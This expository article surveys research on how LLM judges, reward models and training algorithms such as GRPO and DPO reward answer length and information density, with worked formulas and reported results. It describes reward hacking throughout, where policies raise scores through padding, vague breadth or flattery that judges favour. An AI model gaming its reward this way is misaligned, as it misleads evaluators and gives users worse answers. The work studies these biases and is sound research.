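# Length and density incentives when language models judge text

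## How a judge's criteria become a reward, and what length and density mean

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Much of its usefulness as an assistant comes from a later stage of training, in which the model writes answers to questions, each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People can give the scores, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model instead. They also use scores from models to rank finished systems.

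The model that scores or compares answers is the *judge*, and the model in training is the *policy*. The policy learns only from the score, so its answers grow longer if extra words tend to raise the score and shorter if cutting words does. Either change may help the reader, or it may be *reward hacking*, which means raising the score while moving away from the quality it is meant to measure. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length among the superficial features that scoring models tend to learn from human preferences.

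### Three ways to score an answer

A *reward model* learns to score from comparisons. Annotators read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, many thousands of times over, and the reward model learns to give each answer a single number r that accounts for their picks. The usual link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

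P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Only the gap between the two numbers matters. A gap of 0 gives A an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't take their reasons into account. If annotators pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting model scores the longer one higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. *Length bias* is this kind of preference for longer answers even when their content is equally good.

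A judge can also compare two answers directly. Given the question, both answers and some instructions, it names the better answer. A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Win rates can also serve as rewards in training. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators by comparing every pair of outputs for a prompt and rewarding each output with the share of its comparisons that it wins.

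The remaining method breaks the judgement into parts. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, and the judge checks the answer against each one. Let c be 1 when the answer meets a criterion and 0 when it does not, and let w be the criterion's weight. With k criteria, the reward that Gunjal and colleagues use is

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

One study trained a small model on medical and science questions, with 7 to 20 criteria for each question. "Essential" criteria had a weight of 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria had a weight of 0.9 and were worded so that an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake. For example, a rubric with two essential criteria, one optional and one pitfall has a total weight of 3.2. An answer that meets everything except the optional criterion scores 2.9/3.2, or 0.91. Adding a sentence that meets the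 optional criterion raises the score to 1, regardless of the sentence's length.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, describe adding up the points of satisfied criteria as a common approach, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the same weighted sum as the basic form. Yazdani and colleagues instead use the kind of statistical model that underlies educational tests, treating the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the full rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which gave their strongest results overall. The choice probably matters for length, because a single rating can reflect the judge's general impression of a long or short answer, whereas length can affect a sum only through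 the verdicts on particular criteria.

Those criteria are either *presence-based*, which an answer meets by containing something, or *absence-based*, which it meets by avoiding something. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives "Lists at least three symptoms of X" as an example of the first kind and a requirement not to fabricate any eligibility criteria as an example of the second. The paper's formula also allows negative weights for faults, and an answer that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight. Each added sentence could satisfy a presence-based criterion or violate an absence-based one, so the balance between the two kinds affects how much an answer gains from being longer.

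### How small differences become habits

The scores do their work through a training algorithm. A common one is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each question the policy writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and the judge scores them all. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

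Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that every token of an answer (a word or piece of a word) gets the same advantage. If that advantage is positive, the answer's polite opening becomes more likely along with its facts. Accidental pairings like this should mostly cancel out over thousands of questions, but if the longer answers in a group beat the others even slightly more often than chance, the policy drifts towards length.

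Dividing by the standard deviation can make a slight difference count as much as a large one. Suppose seven of eight answers score the same and the eighth scores higher by d. The mean rises by d/8, the standard deviation is about 0.354d, and d cancels out. The eighth answer gets an advantage of about 2.47 and the other seven get −0.35, whether d is 0.01 or 1. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse this effect in systems that recommend films and books. If they reward a title by the share of people who suggested it, a title suggested by one person in forty can earn the same advantage as one suggested by all forty. They regard this as a worst case, and controlling list length was enough for one of their models to train normally with such a reward.

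Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, find the same amplification when the reward is the share of a prompt's constraints that an answer meets. They also describe the opposite failure, in which every answer in a group scores the same, so all advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Together, these effects give minor criteria a lot of influence. For example, Gunjal and colleagues tested one generic rubric that included an item for conciseness. If all of a group's answers meet every other item, the verdicts on conciseness alone determine the direction of the update, however small that item's weight.

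Win rates avoid dividing by a tiny spread of scores, and Wang and colleagues argue that this makes training less sensitive to small biases. Their evidence is from images, and there is some reason to doubt that the argument holds for text. A judge that consistently breaks near-ties in favour of the longer answer will give the longest of several otherwise equal answers a win rate of 1 and the shortest a win rate of 0, however slight its preference for length.

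Answers can also change length for reasons unrelated to the judge. The original GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. Liu and colleagues, who studied mathematics problems with clear right and wrong answers, point out that this reinforces short correct answers more strongly per token and penalizes long wrong answers less. The policy therefore learns to make correct answers shorter and wrong answers longer. Removing both the division by length and the division by the standard deviation stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer.

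### Length, padding and compression

Length is easy to measure by counting words, tokens or characters. Density is harder because it also requires counting what the text conveys.

*Filler* is text that a writer can remove without loss to the reader, and *padding* means adding it. Filler need not be false or repetitive. If someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level, "Water is essential for all known forms of life" is true but still filler. Explaining why the boiling point falls with altitude also makes the answer longer, but it isn't padding for a reader who cooks in the mountains. *Compressed text* is dense because it leaves out explanation, connectives or definitions that the reader needs, as in "H₂O b.p. 100 °C @ 1 atm, ↓ w/ alt." An expert can read that easily but a child would understand almost none of it, so whether text is padded or compressed depends on the reader.

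*Information density* is the amount of distinct content per unit of text. Researchers count that content in several ways, which don't all measure the same thing.

**Claims per word.** This measure divides the number of distinct claims in an answer by its word count, where a *claim* is a single checkable statement. A language model extracts the claims, and duplicates are removed before counting. This is close to what most people mean by density, but the result depends on how finely the model splits statements. For example, "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" may count as one claim or two. An unweighted count also treats a false or irrelevant claim the same as a true and useful one, and words that explain how two claims are related may add nothing to the count.

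**Entities per token** is easy to compute because software can tag the names of people, places, organisations, dates and so on. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) used it for summaries of news articles, counting each entity once. The measure works tolerably for news, much of which reports who did what and where, but badly for explanations. An account of why ice floats may contain hardly any entities. A bare list of names also scores very high even though it asserts nothing.

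Psycholinguists call the number of **propositions per word** *idea density*. A proposition here is roughly a predicate with the things it applies to. "The tall nurse quickly gave the child a vaccine" has three propositions (the giving, the tallness and the quickness) in nine words, so its density is 0.33. Automatic counters estimate the number of propositions from parts of speech, mainly verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions. Idea density captures relations that an entity count misses. But it measures how sentences are built, so unnecessary adjectives raise it as easily as facts do, and a paragraph that makes the same point three times can score as high as one that makes it once.

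**Conditional entropy.** This measure comes from information theory and needs no list of facts. If X is the text and Q is the question, then

H(X | Q) = −Σ p(x, q) log₂ p(x | q)

with the sum over all questions and texts. It is the average number of bits needed to specify the text for someone who already has the question. For a single answer, the corresponding figure is −log₂ p(x | q), its *surprisal*, which a language model can estimate and which researchers can divide by the number of tokens. Exact repetition costs few bits, as it should. Unfortunately, random letters cost a great many, and so do odd phrasing and unexpected falsehoods. The measure captures how unpredictable the words are, which is different from how much they reduce a reader's uncertainty about the thing in question. It also changes with the model that supplies the probabilities.

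### Three answers to one question

Suppose a rubric lists ten equally weighted points. Answer A contains 5 of them in 50 words, answer B contains 8 in 160, and answer C contains 4 in 20. *Coverage* is the weighted share of the rubric's points that an answer contains. The last two columns show the advantages that each choice of reward would produce if the three answers formed one GRPO group.

| Answer | Points | Words | Coverage | Points per word | Advantage if coverage is the reward | Advantage if points per word is the reward |
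|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| B | 8 | 160 | 0.8 | 0.05 | +1.12 | −0.87 |
| C | 4 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.80 | +1.09 |

B ranks first by coverage, so training on coverage would push the policy towards answers like it. Points per word puts C first and B last. A, the middling answer, ranks first under neither rule, but it can rank first under a compromise. For example, coverage minus 0.003 for each word gives A 0.35, C 0.34 and B 0.32. These margins are so thin that a slightly different deduction changes the order.

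Neither rule measures padding. B uses 20 words per point and C uses 5, but the table doesn't show whether B's extra words are filler or explanation that C's reader needs. Points per word can also reward extreme brevity, since an answer that makes one point in four words scores 0.25 and beats all three.

Real criteria rarely specify a formula. Mahmoud and colleagues asked judges to rate conciseness, which their instructions define as "information density, no unnecessary padding". A text could be free of padding without being dense in information. When a criterion contains the word "dense", the judge might respond to the number of points, the number of points per word, the absence of obvious filler, or a clipped style, and the wording alone doesn't determine which.

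### What counts as a controlled study

When a judge gives longer answers higher scores, the cause may be their length or their content, since longer answers often contain more. A controlled study separates the two by varying one while holding the other fixed.

Researchers can vary length while holding content fixed by restating an answer in more words, or adding sentences that contribute nothing, and then checking that the set of claims has not changed. This check can miss useful additions, because an example or definition may help a reader without adding a claim. In that case, a judge that prefers the longer version isn't necessarily biased.

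Adams and colleagues instead varied density while holding length nearly constant. They had GPT-4 summarise 100 news articles and then rewrite each summary four times, adding one to three missing entities each time without increasing the length. The average summary stayed between 67 and 72 tokens while its entities rose from 6.4 to 12.1, so density went from 0.089 to 0.167 entities per token. Style was less well controlled than length, because each rewrite also merged more of the article's sentences into each summary sentence. A reader who dislikes the last version may therefore be objecting to the crowded sentences or to the extra facts.

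A third design edits an answer's content and checks whether the judge still gives credit. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a rubric criterion and had a language model make two versions of each: one with the required content removed and the generic statements kept, and one with generic statements removed and the required content kept. GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, still gave credit to 82.0% of the versions without the required content, compared with 93.1% of the versions with it. For the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 69.8% and 95.0%. Both edits remove text, so the gap between the two versions is better evidence about the effect of content than either figure alone. The judges did respond to the required content, but they usually gave credit without it. Fan and Yoon add that correcting a single wrong award can flip the sign of an answer's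 advantage.

GRPO divides by answer length, which can itself change how long answers get. A fair test of a criterion therefore compares two training runs that use the same algorithm, questions and starting model and differ only in the reward.

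## Length preference in human comparisons and reward models

The comparisons used to train reward models usually favour the longer answer, but only slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer answer was preferred in three datasets. The figure was 55.7% for WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions; 59.6% for technical answers from Stack Exchange, where upvotes determine the preferred answer; and 63.1% for RLCD, a synthetic dataset whose worse answers came from a language model told, for example, to be unhelpful. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a very small gap, with chosen answers averaging 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words.

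By the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model whose only input was which answer is longer would score the longer answer 0.23 higher than the shorter one on WebGPT and 0.54 higher on RLCD.

Such gaps don't prove that anyone likes length for its own sake. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a test set for reward models, short answers are also more common among the rejected ones, but the paper points out that detail matters in long-form writing and that longer answers often contain more useful information. Many of the chosen answers also came from large commercial models, while the rejected ones came mostly from smaller models, so the gap may partly reflect which models wrote the answers. In the comparisons of clinical answers in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers were systematically longer, but preference was associated with lower ratings on the criteria that matter for patient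 safety.

### How a slight skew becomes a strong one

Reward models can exaggerate the skew toward longer answers in their training data. Singhal and colleagues used their reward models to score sets of eight answers to the same question, then computed the correlation between score and length, where 1 would mean that the score always rises with length. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD.

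To see why, they tracked how confidently each reward model ranked each training pair. For most pairs, confidence stayed near zero, meaning the model had learned little from them. The confident rankings largely followed length, and most of the confident mistakes put the longer answer first when people had preferred the shorter one. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to learn, so a few easy pairs had a large influence.

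Singhal and colleagues then trained the policies on these scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, just 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a variant that kept the policy closer to its starting point, 15% remained.

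Their best-known experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

reward = 1 − |n/L − 1|

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and L is the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1, regardless of content. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with average length in tokens in brackets. The last column uses no preference training; the starting model writes eight answers and the longest is used.

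| Dataset | Starting length | Ordinary reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 58% (230) | 56% (118) | 48% (141) |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 58% (257) | 59% (252) | 57% (249) |
| RLCD | 59 | 63% (94) | 64% (98) | 52% (117) |

The formula reproduced almost all of the gains from preference training, but the table doesn't support attributing those gains to length alone. On WebGPT, the length-only policy wrote only 18 tokens more than the starting model and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text but lost slightly more often than it won. Singhal and colleagues suspect that PPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model pushed the policy to add description instead of repetition. Without that penalty, the length-only win rates were 53%, 58% and 51%. The judges were simulated annotators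 built on OpenAI's models, which may have had a length bias of their own. The experiment does show that the learned reward models added very little beyond a crude formula.

They also tested the cause more directly by removing pairs until the data no longer favoured longer answers, then training new reward models. This worked well on Stack Exchange, where the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. A policy trained with the new reward model averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the simulated annotators preferred it to the ordinary PPO policy 57% of the time. Only the preference data had changed, so the original reward model must have been responsible for much of the earlier growth in length. On WebGPT, however, the balanced data produced a reward model that picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation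 fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so a balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a neutral reward model.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same kind of correlation with Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. It was 0.39 for a setup based on BLOOMZ, 0.26 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca. Answer length after PPO grew in the opposite order: 2% for BLOOMZ, 7% for LLaMA and 34% for Alpaca. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to predict a policy's behaviour from a correlation alone. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a reward model may rely on length to a different degree in a test set than in the answers a policy produces when optimized to raise its score. They also found that penalizing length made one policy more overconfident.

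Shen and colleagues also trained a policy to summarise posts, with and without the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The summaries averaged 51 in length with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 preferred the shorter summaries, 58% to 42%.

### Matched pairs for length, jargon and vagueness

Correlations can't separate the effect of length from the effects of other features that long answers share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore built pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature. The pairs tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

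GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer to each question, then rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote it again to reduce the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original. If rewriting itself makes text smoother or blander, it should affect both rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four open reward models scored the same pairs.

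The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The reward models chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Both groups favored lists at similar rates, with the reward models choosing them 89.5% of the time.

A reward model and a group of people can pick the longer version equally often but on different pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often the reward models went against the human majority on individual pairs. The models did so on 12.6% of list pairs and 40.6% of flattery pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs each, which is worse than chance. The average over all five features was 39.4%, which implies that the figure for length was below about 44%.

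The length pairs can differ in more than length. GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, but in one of the paper's examples it expanded a 10-word sentence about exercise to 41 words by adding jogging, cycling and a recommended 30 minutes a day. It also rephrased stronger muscles as "muscular fortification". Someone who rejects that version may be reacting to the stilted wording as much as to the length.

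Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models differed from people most on length and vagueness. They chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Vagueness can be mistaken for density. For the vague version, GPT-4o had to make the answer sound comprehensive by touching briefly on many aspects without enough detail about any of them. For the specific version, it had to pick the aspect most relevant to the question and cover it in more depth, at about the same length.

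The paper's example of a vague answer is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." By a simple count, it makes four claims in 12 words, or 0.33 claims per word. The specific answer begins "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", which makes three claims in 10 words, or 0.30 per word, before it starts to explain how. The vague answer is denser by this measure, but supporting health and enhancing well-being are nearly the same thing, and most readers already believe both. Deduplication might merge those two claims, but it wouldn't make the others more informative.

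The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time. In one case, the question was how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. People preferred an answer that described specific methods, including training neural networks on dialogues that contain ambiguities, while the reward models preferred one that briefly covered objectives, data, technologies, evaluation, applications, challenges and prospects.

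There are reasons for caution about the vagueness result. The questions were about research on language technology, where readers usually want specifics, and a beginner who wants an overview might reasonably prefer breadth. The human judges for these pairs were also three of the paper's authors, because the topics required expertise, though they agreed with each other more often than the judges of any other feature did.

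Some of these preferences probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models, when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have amplified such patterns. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and the preferred answer in the matched pairs was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

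The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with extra training. For each feature, they took 500 to 1,000 pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep ranking the chosen answer first. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often reward models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
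|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The correction clearly helped with jargon and vagueness. It also made the reward models choose the longer version less often, but there is no clear evidence that they agreed with people more about length. They may have learned to penalize length even when people preferred it. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The researchers didn't train policies on the corrected reward models, so the effect on the policies' answers is unknown.

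### Newer reward models that penalize verbosity

Penalizing length can go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this with school mathematics problems, where it's easy to lengthen a solution while keeping its final answer correct. For each problem, they collected a correct solution from the model Llama 3.1 8B (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). They then had the same model expand the correct solution to 477 words by adding explanation and context.

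A reward model that scores only correctness should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in both versions. The table shows how often five reward models ranked the correct solution higher.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution ranked first | Verbose correct solution ranked first | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
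| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers rather than mathematical skill. The four newer reward models had the opposite bias, against verbose answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can overcorrect. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, ranked a wrong answer above a verbose correct one almost 44% of the time.

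It's unclear how much of this is a bias against length itself. The rewriting prompt specified the same final answer, but a small model that adds 300 words of explanation may introduce mistakes. It might also be reasonable for a reward model to penalize padding, but few people would want that penalty to outweigh the one for a wrong answer.

The same newer reward models looked biased *towards* length on another test. On RewardBench2, a varied set of questions and answers, the correlation between score and length was 0.27 to 0.47 for the four newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. But these figures combine different questions, some of which need longer answers than others. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the correlation within a question matters more. Fein and colleagues measured that with 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts and found correlations between −0.06 and 0.17. Ignoring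 sign, they averaged 0.10, compared with 0.32 when the answers were pooled across prompts.

These values are much lower than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found in 2023. The prompts and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but developers have probably removed much of the crude preference for length. Some recent test sets don't reflect this change. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds one from real human votes by selecting pairs in which the losing answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and has at least as much formatting. The set is good for catching reward models that favour length, but it can't detect overcorrection, because a model that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

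### Length changes from the training algorithm

Even with a neutral scorer, GRPO's division by answer length can change how long answers get. With an advantage of −1, a 100-token answer receives a penalty of 0.01 per token and a 400-token answer receives 0.0025. Liu and colleagues found the same division in open-source versions of PPO, including the one in the widely used library TRL. Singhal and colleagues also used TRL, so the code may have caused some of the growth in answer length in their experiments. It can't explain all of the growth, because changing the preference data was enough to make the Stack Exchange answers shrink.

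*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the division pushes answers to be shorter when the policy's accuracy is high and longer when it is low. The two pressures roughly balance in GRPO, so the overall effect is modest. It is stronger in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. The same reasoning should apply when a judge gives graded scores. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the division should mostly lengthen the below-average answers and shorten the above-average ones.

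Measurements on mathematics problems fit this account. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left correct ones at 212. That comparison used only 100 test questions, so it includes relatively few wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) investigates the cause using a simpler training method in place of GRPO. Training on both correct and incorrect answers led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. Some researchers had taken such growth in length as a sign that models were learning to reason.

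One alternative, used by the algorithm DAPO, is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same weight. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) sets out both formulas and finds that, for one small model, wrong answers were much longer than correct ones after training with GRPO's formula.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) has a different problem. It skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The implied reward for answer y to question x is

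β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the policy, π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so length matters. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the sum rises by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 5 for a 500-token answer. When the preferred answer is the longer one, small changes to many tokens can satisfy the training objective without teaching the policy much about quality.

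*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that answers grew substantially longer under DPO on two standard datasets of human feedback and across a range of settings. The paper links this growth to answers unlike those in the training data, for which DPO's implicit reward is less reliable. Public preference data also favour longer answers, so this result doesn't separate the algorithm's effect from that of the data. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) provides stronger evidence that the algorithm contributes. It changed how DPO treats the probabilities of long answers. The modified version's answers were 10–40% shorter and performed better, so ordinary DPO had been adding unnecessary length.

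### How over-long assistants are

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measured the resulting verbosity in finished assistants. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts that need only a very short reply: 126 simple factual questions, 118 requests for a single line of code, and 60 unclear messages such as "help", where the assistant should ask what the user wants. Each prompt has a minimal reference answer, and a reply's score is the number of extra characters it uses. The overall score is the average of the median scores for the three types of prompt.

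GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, was the least wordy of 76 models, with about 23 extra characters. GPT-4 had 51, and GPT-5.2, the ninth least wordy, had 87. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter", while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also gave its diameter and compared it with other planets.

YapBench doesn't show that assistants are steadily getting wordier. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the correlation between date and excess length was only 0.21, so date accounts for about 4% of the variation, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. The tests also predate the models released in 2026. They ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), so the results may not match what people see in consumer apps. YapBench also doesn't check correctness, so a wrong answer scores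 as well as a right one of the same length.

The results also vary widely by type of prompt. Grok 4 Fast added a median of 1.5 characters to one-line code but 153.5 to factual answers. GPT-5.2 added 21 characters to code, 49.5 to factual answers and 190 to its replies to unclear messages. A general preference for length should lengthen all three, so much of the excess probably comes from specific habits, such as offering background facts or guessing what an unclear message means.

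## Whether LLM judges favour length or information

A judge may favour a long answer for its extra words or for its extra facts, and the difference matters for training. If words alone raise the score, a policy can score higher by repeating itself. If the judge responds to information, repetition doesn't help, but the policy still scores higher by adding facts that the reader didn't need.

### Splitting the win rate in two

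Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges favour information, and that length matters mainly because longer answers contain more of it. They used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote the reference answers, so its own ordinary answers score 50% by definition.

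They start from a formula for how good an answer seems to the judge:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

*Desirability* is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, and is independent of length by definition. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy.

This entropy differs from the average surprisal described earlier. The paper cites the mathematician John von Neumann's version, which uses a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on add up to 1:

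S = −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + …)

The paper follows earlier work in which the matrix summarises how a language model represents a text internally. Entropy is low when the token representations point in similar directions and high when they spread out. Repeating the text adds tokens but hardly any new directions, so Hu and colleagues treat the information mass as unchanged.

They then tried to vary one component at a time by changing GPT-4's instructions. In the tests of desirability, they kept the entropy as close as possible to that of the ordinary answers. An answer pasted three times lost to the single copy more often than it won. Answers full of trivia and unrelated anecdotes lost by a wide margin, as did biased, contradictory, illogical and offensive ones. Answers written under instructions to stay relevant or reason logically won more than 50% of the time.

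In the tests of information mass, GPT-4 wrote concise answers limited to the most important points or detailed answers covering every relevant aspect. The detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons with ordinary answers, and the concise answers won 16.0%.

A final prompt asked for rich detail, relevance and logic together. It raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.16%. Averaged over six sets of questions, the same added instruction raised Llama 3 70B's win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers from 37.8% to 59.7%, putting the weaker model ahead.

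### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to see how much of such a gain depends on length. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to every question, one in each of five length bands (0–200 words, 200–400 and so on up to 1,000). The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. (Regression-adjusted win rates instead correct for length after the judge has chosen.) Twenty-five people with expertise in language models compared the same answers. The table gives the win rates of GPT-4's answers under three prompts.

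| Prompt | GPT-4 as judge, ordinary references | People, ordinary references | GPT-4 as judge, matched references | People, matched references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

Matching for length cuts the combined prompt's advantage from 20 points to 8 and the detailed prompt's from 16 to 5. So 60–65% of the advantage was associated with the extra length, including whatever information it carried. The rest may have come from better organisation or a better choice of points.

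The human columns show that people rejected the concise answers even more often than GPT-4 did, and that their preference for detailed answers was only about 4 points weaker. On these questions, people share most of GPT-4's apparent preference for length.

GPT-4 and people do disagree on some questions. In one of the paper's examples, where the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of roughly 600 words while people preferred a much shorter one. When both answers were long, they agreed.

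Hu and colleagues also used the matched references to study direct preference optimization, which lengthened the answers of three TÜLU 2 models by about 40%. The smallest model gained 4.7 points against ordinary references and 3.2 against matched ones, while the largest gained 8.3 and 7.0. About two thirds to five sixths of the improvement remained against matched references, so the training did more than make the answers longer.

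The matching is rough because each band is 200 words wide. A 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference, which may partly explain why concise answers still lost 72% of their matched comparisons. Writing to a word limit may also make the references slightly worse. References in the 200–400 band averaged 355 words, nearly the same length as GPT-4's ordinary answers, but won only 47.3% of comparisons with them.

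### Total information and density

The central claim of the paper, whose final version appeared in 2025, is plausible. But the experiments support it less directly than the formula suggests, because Hu and colleagues assume the split between desirability and information mass and then interpret each result in terms of it. The references for the five length bands illustrate this problem. The table compares them with GPT-4's ordinary answers, and the "entropy per 100 words" column divides the paper's entropy by its word counts.

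| Band | Average words | Entropy | Entropy per 100 words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 0.347 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 0.162 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 0.112 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 0.088 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 0.069 | 67.0% |

Answers in the longest band have the highest entropy but a lower win rate than those in the next-longest band. Hu and colleagues attribute this to lower desirability, for example because very long answers are less consistent. That may be right, but they did not measure desirability separately, so their formula would also have fit a win rate that kept rising.

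Words and entropy also rise together through every row, so a judge that liked longer answers up to about 700 words would produce the same pattern. The comparison of concise, ordinary and detailed answers has the same problem. Only the pasted answers cleanly separate length from information, because they triple the words and add no information. They show that GPT-4 doesn't reward length that comes from repeating the same text. But few policies would learn to paste an answer three times, and a judge can notice pasted text far more easily than the same point reworded.

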